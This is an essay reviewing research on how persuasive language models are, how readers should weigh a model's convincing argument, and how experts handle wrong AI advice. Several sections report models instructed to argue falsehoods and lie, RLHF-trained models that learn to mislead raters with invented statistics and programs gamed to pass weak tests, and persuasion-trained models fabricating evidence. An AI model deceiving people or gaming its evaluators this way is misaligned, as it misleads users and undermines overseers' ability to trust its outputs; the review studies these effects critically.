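A fair test has the same persuader argue for both true and false claims, as in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers per question, and earned money for correct answers. A fifth of them worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

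When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% when paid humans argued for it. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the humans. Claude's lead was about three times as large when it was misleading people, partly because the humans already succeeded 85% of the time with right answers, which left Claude little room to do better.

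The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for something true than for something false. In these figures it is 43 points for Claude and 50 for the humans, but many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway, and they still count as successes for the persuader. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people get a question right on their own. A persuader who raises this to 89% has gained 19 points, and one who raises the share choosing the wrong answer from 30% to 46% has gained 16. The two gains are nearly equal, although the success rates are 43 points apart. Persuasion did have an effect in both directions, since Claude made quiz takers more accurate than people working alone when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

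Liu and colleagues also analysed the persuaders' language and suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction than the humans. Conviction isn't evidence that a claim is true if the persuader was told to express it.

Claude was instructed to mislead in half of its conversations. More commonly, users meet a model that is meant to answer correctly but gets something wrong and then explains its answer well. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people. Each of them saw 20 short descriptions, either of school students or of adults from an old census, and judged whether the student would pass a class or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied a prediction each time and was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely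 persuasive style.

The explanations did not measurably change how often people judged correctly. They did make people follow the model more often, at least when the explanation was neutral. With the extremely persuasive style, this effect seemed to wear off, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. An unplanned analysis suggests why following a mostly correct model more often did not help. People who saw only the prediction could sometimes tell when it was wrong, and they followed it less often in those cases. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people lost part of this ability. This happened even though participants learned the correct answer after every judgement.

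Here the explanations apparently made the model's mistakes harder to spot, although seeing the reasoning should help readers find them. The model's reasons for a wrong prediction were probably as plausible as its reasons for a right one, and readers had no other information to tell which predictions were right.

### An adviser who is always wrong

People usually use a chatbot more than once, so they might learn from experience how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test this. They chose 30 questions that have a definite answer but mislead most people's intuition. One asks what happens to the water level in a pool if someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and drops it into the water. The level goes down, and only 19% of the people in a preliminary test got this right.

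Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for at most five minutes each, and could change their answers. The advisor was a model instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. It built up a record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often it persuaded them.

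Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the final question was one the participant was unsure about. In the third experiment, the final question was the one on which the participant was both right and most confident. This made the adviser's task harder, since it had to talk them out of a correct belief. The table gives the share of people whom the adviser persuaded in the final conversation.

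| Experiment | Average confidence in the final question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust an adviser that kept getting things wrong if they were given feedback. Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect, and the 10-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. People who were nearly certain of a correct answer gave it up about half the time when advised to by a model that had been wrong in every previous conversation. The researchers estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

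Even with feedback, participants were slow to stop following the adviser. In the first experiment, those who had just seen it fail four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still followed it on the fifth question. They rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them as almost equally likely explanations for its failures.

Jones and colleagues found little sign that people trust an unfamiliar adviser cautiously at first and grow more confident as it proves itself. Their fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the humans persuaded 50%. A good record could hardly raise the model's figure. Trust in the model started high and fell only when feedback gave people a reason to lower it.

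Feedback of this kind is rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't know. They may find out years later whether its financial or medical advice was good, and by then many other causes have affected the result. As Jones and colleagues point out, some historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

The conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average, and the model could write at most 300 characters at a time. It therefore can't have succeeded by making a large number of claims, which is the leading explanation for why models were more persuasive than champion debaters in political discussions. How the model treated the other person seems to have mattered. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, and flattery predicted success better than any other tactic.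 If the adviser's first message flattered the participant, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. Mathematical arguments, which the models used more when they were defending the right answer, had no clear relation to success. These are correlations, and a model may also flatter people who are already starting to agree. GPT-5 flattered far less than the older GPT-4.5 and still persuaded most people.

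The participants in the first three experiments were students, who earned course credit whatever they answered. People with more at stake might be more careful, which would fit the paid quiz, where Claude's lead faded.

### Models that argue well and judge arguments badly

In these experiments, the researchers assigned the models a side. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, doubt that a model needs to understand a debate to conduct one convincingly. So even when a model picks its own arguments, a reader may not be able to infer from their persuasiveness that it weighed the reasons.

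One study collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model, on subjects from the merits of cats to the legalisation of cannabis. In 28 of the debates, GPT-4 Turbo followed formal debating rules, which specify, for instance, how a debater may answer a challenge. Five professional annotators then judged whether each argument in the transcripts gave reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, whether they made the conclusion more likely, and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. These are roughly the criteria for a cogent argument. Four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions about the same transcripts.

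The human annotators' judgments of the arguments agreed closely, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6. A typical model error was to mark an argument as giving no reasons when the annotators had found some. The models' verdicts also matched their own marks less often. They named the debater with the higher total score as the winner in 55% of cases on average, compared with 73% for the human annotators. Draws made up 24% of the human verdicts and almost none of the models'.

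De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models cannot show that they understand what they are talking about, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The models that marked the transcripts were not the ones that had debated, so no single model was shown to argue well and judge badly. GPT-4o reached an agreement of 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant, which is well above chance. The models are also old. The evidence that they were persuasive is thin, since only 11% of the people who debated the rule-following GPT-4 Turbo, about three people, said they had changed their minds.

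A model could be good at writing persuasive arguments but mediocre at assessing them. If so, readers can't take a well-made argument as a sign that the model has checked whether its premises support its conclusion.

### When does truth help a persuader?

The most detailed evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues. When people were unsure of their own view, the researchers found no sign that the model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the final conversations of the first experiment, the model persuaded people 82% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a right one, a difference that could be due to chance.

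The researchers then pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which a model disagreed with the participant and its record so far could not have revealed whether it was right. The model succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. True answers had an advantage of about 1 point among people who had been 50% confident beforehand, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident.

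Almost all of the advantage of true arguments came from people who were confident in the right answer and therefore harder to mislead. Among people who had the right answer, the model's estimated success fell from 82% if they were 50% confident to 60% if they were 90% confident. Among people who had the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. The advantage is weak evidence that true arguments are more persuasive in themselves, since they were hardly more successful than false ones with unsure people.

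Confidence therefore protects readers only if what they are confident about is true. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. The questions were chosen for being tricky, so people are presumably better calibrated in everyday life, but a reader can't tell from how sure she feels which of her firm beliefs are mistaken.

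The advantage of true answers over false ones also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer and no reasons. They accepted true hints 25% of the time and false ones 32% of the time, even on questions where they had been confident. Participants who could talk to the adviser but got no feedback accepted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time on the first four questions. This fits Mill's idea that discussion exposes the weakness of a false position. The comparison is confounded, though, because in this experiment an adviser that argued for a true answer had also been right on all the earlier questions.

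Participants without feedback often rejected a false answer on a question they felt sure about, but then trusted the same adviser on the next question as readily as people whose adviser had always been right. They seem to have been confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

How much truth helps may also depend on who is arguing. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. This smaller gap could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to establish that it really differs from the human gap. Humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer they had themselves rejected at the start. Many people find it hard to make a good case for something they believe is false, which protects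 their listeners, but a model has less of this difficulty or none.

GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the participant was right. Over all four experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. Without the concessions, the overall truth advantage is small enough that chance could just about explain it. If newer models follow instructions more strictly, readers will lose this protection, at least where someone has instructed the model to defend a falsehood.

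It is also unclear whether truth itself gave the models their advantage. The true answer to these questions is usually the one the model would give if asked, so a model may just argue better for its own answer. If so, its advantage would vanish on questions it would get wrong. Human advisers provide some evidence against this explanation, since they argued for true answers about equally well whether they had first got the question wrong (57%) or right (55%).

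Jones and colleagues expect their results to hold for other questions of science and reasoning, but are unsure about subjects such as politics and ethics. Feedback helped people in these experiments, and so did starting with the confidence of someone who knows the answer. On a conceptual question, nobody can give feedback and few readers have that confidence. Discussion may still help if a false position is hard enough to defend. In the best example from the experiments, the models had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its ten-day size on day five. They gave up in 54% of these conversations, because anyone who counts back one doubling from day ten arrives at day nine. On 11 of the 30 questions, they never gave up. Nobody has measured how many mistaken positions in philosophy are as hard to defend as the one about the sourdough.

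## If a model's argument convinces you, how likely is it to be right?

The answer depends on how often the same author would have convinced you of something false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the exact relation. The evidence here is the fact that you read the argument and found it convincing. "Right" means that the conclusion is true, so a poor argument for a true claim still counts as right. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is:

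posterior odds = prior odds × P(convinced | right) / P(convinced | wrong)

The prior odds are the odds you would have given the claim before reading the argument, and the posterior odds are those you should give it afterwards. P(convinced | right) is the probability that the argument convinces you if the claim is right. The likelihood ratio is P(convinced | right) divided by P(convinced | wrong). If it equals 1, the author is equally likely to convince you whether the claim is right or wrong, so your being convinced is no evidence that it is right.

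### Two authors

Suppose 30% of a set of claims are right, or odds of 3 to 7. Nora's arguments convince you 60% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. Her likelihood ratio is 3, so if she convinces you, the odds that she is right rise to 9 to 7, a probability of 0.56. Felix convinces you 90% of the time when he is right and 75% of the time when he is wrong. His likelihood ratio is 1.2, so if he convinces you, the probability that he is right rises only to 0.34. The table shows the results if both argue for the same 1,000 claims.

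| | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims that convince you (out of 300) | 180 | 270 |
| Wrong claims that convince you (out of 700) | 140 | 525 |
| Share of the convincing claims that are right | 56% | 34% |

Felix is the more persuasive author whether he is right or wrong, and you should believe him less.

Nora's truth advantage is 40 percentage points and Felix's is 15, but the difference between the two rates can mislead, because Bayes' rule uses their ratio. An author who convinced you 10% of the time when right and 1% of the time when wrong would have a truth advantage of only 9 points but a likelihood ratio of 10. One convincing argument from this author would raise the probability that the conclusion is right from 0.3 to 0.81, even though the author rarely convinces you.

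Language models have so far looked more like Felix. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues pooled, the models' likelihood ratio was only 1.14, which would raise a prior probability of 0.3 to 0.33.

The prior matters as much as the ratio. If 5% of claims as surprising as this one are right, even Nora's convincing argument raises the probability that it is right to only 0.14.

### The best of ten drafts

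Now suppose that Nora writes ten drafts for each claim and shows you only the one you would find most convincing. You will be convinced unless all ten would have failed. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.4¹⁰, about 0.0001, when she is right and 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, when she is wrong. She therefore has a nearly 100% chance of convincing you when she is right and an 89% chance when she is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.12 and the posterior to 0.32, lower than Felix's, although each draft is no more deceptive than before.

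| Drafts written | Convinced if right | Convinced if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 99% | 67% | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 0.32 |

You lose the information because you never see the other nine drafts. If you read all ten and six convinced you, the probability that the claim is right would be 0.95. If only two did, it would be 0.015. Selection makes these two cases look the same. A human author seldom writes ten full drafts of an essay, but anyone can get ten from a chatbot in a few minutes and share one. The Zurich researchers did much the same on Reddit.

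The figures hold only if the drafts are independent, and drafts by one model are not. They tend to use the same points in a different order, so a reader who rejects one will probably reject the next. If readers always accepted or rejected all ten together, selection would make no difference and the posterior would stay at 0.56. If the overlap is similar for right and wrong claims, the true posterior is between 0.32 and 0.56.

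Drafts for true and false claims may not overlap to the same degree, though. Suppose that a false claim usually has a flaw that shows in every draft, like the claim about the sourdough starter, so that ten drafts convince you no more often than one, while drafts for true claims vary independently. The chance that you are convinced is then nearly 100% for a true claim and 20% for a false one, and the posterior rises to 0.68, so selection has helped you. Suppose instead that every draft for a true claim rests on the same technical step, which you either follow or don't, while a false claim can be defended in many different ways. The chances are then 60% and 89%, the posterior falls to 0.22, and being convinced should make you less confident than before. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common.

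### Training on approval

Post-training on ratings applies the same selection on a far larger scale. Even if a user sees only one draft, many thousands of earlier choices by raters have shaped the model that wrote it. Training can raise the share of answers that are right, which is the reader's prior, but it can also raise the rate at which wrong answers convince. The net effect depends on which of these the model learns more easily.

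Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models that were small for the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict human ratings and then grades the first model's answers. One of the study's models answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs, which only had to pass the two simplest tests to earn a reward, a rule that imitated a hurried human tester. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the output, with more money for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program.

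| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from general chat | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the second kind of reward, the readers' judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

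The last column estimates P(convinced | wrong). Since P(convinced | right) can't be more than 1, the likelihood ratio in the first row was at most 1/0.702, or about 1.4, after training. Being convinced could therefore raise a prior of 0.3 to at most 0.38, compared with 0.48 before training.

The students spent slightly longer evaluating the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the reading model invented evidence clumsily and sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it invented plausible statistics and defended the same answer throughout. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of approval, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people much less.

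### How far the 2024 result holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious problem in the code. During training, the program cut each passage so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The model that gave the reward was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not tell whether the trained model was right, and the trained model could learn only to sound right.

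In one of the three settings, the reading task with general chat ratings, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the 28% of answers that were still wrong would have been to people. They also did not rerun the programming task, where they found milder cuts. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly it shows up in a normal training run.

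Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because hurried human judges don't check long passages either. That describes some raters fairly, but it is a poor description of a developer who wants correct answers. The size of the 2024 effect is therefore doubtful as evidence about ordinary post-training, but the effect is more useful as evidence about what happens when raters cannot check the answer. A rater of a conceptual argument has no passage to look up, so her situation is closer to the broken experiment than to the repaired one, although she does have the whole argument in front of her, including any bad step.

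The repaired experiment also shows that a reader can rely on a model's record instead of its arguments. If a model is right 72% of the time on some kind of question, you can be about 72% confident in its answers to such questions, even if its arguments have a likelihood ratio of 1. But a record requires answers that somebody has checked, and for conceptual questions there are none.

Later work supports the general worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. More than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the trained model more often used empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

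The newest experiment goes further by rewarding persuasion itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small models acted as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A larger model acted as the juror, and the prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the accused should be convicted. When the juror started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for another. The juror therefore ended at about 96% on average. Since the cases surely differed in strength, its final belief can hardly have depended on the evidence. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six.

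Honest methods such as appeals to logic also went with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. The best remedy that Wei and colleagues found combined instructions on acceptable methods, a few clean examples and a penalty for misconduct. Another model could spot fabrications to penalise because each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The juror was also a program, and people may be harder or easier to fool. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, likewise found that training with a reward for persuasion makes even small models significantly more persuasive, so small developers could do it too.

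### Crackpots, coin flips and interested parties

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) describes the same problem with arguments written by people. Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different ancient history, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. When he read other crackpots, their theories explained Noah's flood by the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, or a meteor strike, and each seemed practically proven. They could not all be true, so he knew that wrong arguments about ancient history convinced him nearly every time. Right arguments could not convince him much more often, so being convinced was almost no evidence that an argument was right (a likelihood ratio close to 1). He concluded that in this field he should ignore arguments and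 accept what professors of archaeology believe.

Alexander's estimate is about a reader and a field, while *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) looks at how the speaker chooses what to say. In its example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

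| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and reported how they landed | 0.89 |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 0.59 |
| Reports every head, so the other seven flips were tails | 0.06 |

The three speakers use the same true words. Checking every fact in a model's argument is like confirming that those three flips were heads. The reader still needs to know how the model selected those facts, and nobody knows this in detail for a trained model. Demski adds in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that the Bayesian treatment runs into mathematical trouble here, connected with the problem of assigning probabilities to logical claims.

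Selection also changes how you should interpret a weak argument. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* models arguments as random data points and finds that, once someone has filtered them, a weak argument against your view can rationally make you more sure of it. Nora's ten drafts are an extreme case. If the best of them fails to convince you, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1,024, and the probability that she is right drops from 0.3 to about 0.0004.

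The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) reached a more hopeful result. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* asks when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who want to influence the decision. One such person may be enough if the decision-maker is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what that person wants. For example, suppose a car dealer can prove a car's mileage but doesn't mention it. A shrewd buyer assumes the worst, so any dealer whose car is better than that benefits from showing the proof. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, even competition between several interested parties is generally not enough, although it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

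This works because the information is verifiable, meaning that the dealer can keep quiet but can't lie. Language models can invent statistics, so a reader has to check their claims before the result applies. She must also know what to ask about. A reader new to a subject won't notice a missing objection, just as someone who has never heard of mileage won't notice that the dealer left it out.

### Can a sceptical reader still learn anything?

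Alexander wrote his essay in response to a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that you should accept the conclusion of a valid proof. A reader who agrees with every good argument but keeps her old opinion can never find out that she was wrong.

Under Bayes' rule, a convincing argument should leave your probability unchanged only if its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Otherwise the evidence from convincing arguments adds up. Starting from 0.3, three independent convincing arguments from Nora bring the probability above 0.9. Felix would need seventeen in a row to get that high, so you can learn from him, but slowly. Seventeen arguments from the same model would not be enough, because they would share most of their content and any mistakes in it.

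A reader who knows the subject can also check an argument's steps herself instead of relying on the feeling of being convinced. Her evidence is then the result of the check, and a wrong step is unlikely to pass. The likelihood ratio can be very high, as it is for a mathematical proof that she has followed line by line. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments just because somebody selected them. A reader who knows a debate well has probably already met the best points on her own side, so a new point against it should count in full, but a reader hearing one side of a question for the first time has good reason to be wary.

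Alexander also applies his own rule narrowly. He trusts his reasoning in most cases, except in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He admits that although people who never learned to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is false.

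The objection is strongest where there is no settled opinion, as in much of philosophy and alignment research. A reader there can't defer to a consensus or check the conclusion, so ignoring arguments would leave her with whatever she happened to believe first. But she can become harder to convince. Suppose that reading more strictly cuts the rate at which Felix's wrong arguments convince her from 75% to 37.5%, and the rate for his right arguments from 90% to 80%. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.1, and a convincing argument now raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.48 instead of 0.34. She can test whether stricter reading has this effect by trying it on arguments whose quality she already knows.

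## Are experts misled less often than ordinary readers?

Wrong advice from a machine probably misleads experts less often than lay people, but it still misleads them often. The best evidence comes from medicine, and very few studies have tested experts on the long arguments that reviewers have to judge. Most experiments on persuasion by language models use members of the public. In the 2026 conversations about British policy, the models' lead was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

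An expert might have three advantages over a lay reader. She knows more facts, so she may notice that a premise is false. She may also be better at finding flaws in reasoning, such as a conclusion that goes further than the evidence. Because judging such work is part of her job, she may spend days on an argument where a lay reader spends minutes. Distinguishing these advantages matters to a reviewer, who can set aside more time but can't quickly learn a new field. Nobody seems to have varied the three separately, so the evidence for each is indirect.

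### Knowledge of the facts

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest comparison of more and less experienced experts, a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. Each radiologist sorted 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) into standard categories. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product that the researchers had in fact simulated. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

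| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to accuracy. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower than with right suggestions. Experience brings both practice and knowledge, and the study can't show which of them helped. The suggestions also came without reasons, so the study didn't test how well radiologists judge arguments.

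Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others. It also describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below its level without advice. These results agree with those of Jones and colleagues, whose model was less able to mislead people who were already confident of the right answer.

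In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Other physicians, who did not know who had received which advice, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

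Part of this loss may come from missing good advice rather than from being misled. The physicians with flawed advice did not receive three correct recommendations that the others did, and the trial had no group without any advice. An earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests that missing good advice may lower scores only slightly. It gave 50 physicians their usual resources, either with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model made poor use of a tool that could have helped them a lot.

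The two groups may have behaved so differently because these physicians had to put their own questions to the model, whereas the physicians in Pakistan could read a ready-made recommendation. Expertise did not make either group good at telling right advice from wrong. A reviewer can also make both mistakes, accepting bad arguments and rejecting good ones. If she distrusts everything a model writes, she will accept few bad arguments but will also reject the good ones.

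These findings apply only partly to research arguments, because the physicians and radiologists were judging advice about a single case with a known answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study in radiology, notes that earlier work mostly measured whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations affect physicians' decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, confident language makes experts more likely to defer, but that this has not been directly tested.

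### Skill at finding flaws

Mathematics is a better test of whether experts can find a flaw in an argument, because a proof either has a faulty step or doesn't. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five conjectures they had written in their own specialty, which is choosing the best set of items when each extra item adds less value as the set grows. A strong student should be able to prove each conjecture within a day. They gave the model one or two relevant papers but no hints, and it nearly solved three of the problems. On one of these it proved a different result from the one they expected, and when they checked, they found that it refuted their conjecture.

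GPT-5's proofs for the other two problems had deep flaws, but Feldman and Karbasi found them "plausible and even convincing" until they examined them in detail. They knew the subject well, since one of the papers they had given the model was their own.

The errors in one of these proofs took different abilities to find. GPT-5 relied on a standard tool, the Lovász extension, which works for one class of functions but not for the broader class in the problem. Only someone who knows the tool would notice. It also dropped a factor from a lower bound, although it had stated that the factor was at most 1. This is like arguing that a sum is at least 0.8 × 50 and therefore at least 50. A patient reader could find this mistake with school mathematics. Finally, GPT-5 justified a doubtful inequality with a reason that supported a slightly different one. A reader who checks only that each step has a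 justification will miss this.

On the other problem it failed to solve, GPT-5 proposed almost the same algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. After studying the model's faulty analysis, they concluded that the proof was harder than they had thought and that their idea might not be enough. They had therefore overestimated the idea before GPT-5 proposed it. Experts may well be easier to convince when an argument reaches the conclusion they expected, though two problems are far too few to establish this.

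Experts sometimes reject a model's work with confidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. Claude worked as an agent, able to run experiments, search the web and write up the results by itself. It had six days, $3,000 for running costs and further money for computing. One of the researchers behind each paper then graded the result like a conference submission, from 1 to 6. The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections, and the graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

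Their objections again drew on both knowledge and skill. Viet Nguyen, who graded the work on tables, wrote that most of it repeated part of what earlier papers had done, an objection that requires knowing those papers. He also called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal could work after testing a few without success, a mistake that anyone who reads closely can see.

The agent could ask a second copy of the model to review its draft, and it also used outside AI reviewing tools. These AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as hand-picked examples. But they listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agent added caveats instead of starting again. Its internal reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", while the humans rejected the work outright. The human experts were better at recognising which flaws mattered most. It is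 unknown whether the AI reviewers could recognise good work, because neither paper was good.

None of the AI papers the experts graded was successful either, so the result does not show how well they tell good papers from bad ones. They knew an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same question, so they may have been harsher than an ordinary reviewer.

More importantly, these papers were not persuasive. One grader called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments failed. The case studies therefore show that experts reject weak work when it is hard to read and openly reports its negative results. A fluent paper with a hidden error would be a much harder test.

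General training in reading AI output doesn't seem to be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that covered, among other things, how to evaluate such output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. Some saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations alone, while the others also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the help came from a second opinion, the result isn't evidence that physicians can learn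 to spot the errors by reading.

### Time

GPT-5 wrote each of the two wrong proofs in Feldman and Karbasi's study in less than 12 minutes. Checking was so laborious that they limited the study to five problems and one model. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to check. This suggests that experts are misled less often when they have more time, but measuring by how much would take an experiment that gave some of them an hour and others a week. Extra time doesn't always help, since the programming students in the study by Wen and colleagues spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still approved more of the wrong ones.

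Mathematicians can save most of the time it takes to check a proof by having a computer do it. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had several copies of GPT-5 write and criticise proofs, then verified the final proof with Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A human only had to confirm that the premises and conclusion in the Lean version matched the original problem. The method solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and nearly a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. An expert who uses Lean doesn't have to rely on how convincing the proof seems, and her remaining task is small enough to do carefully.

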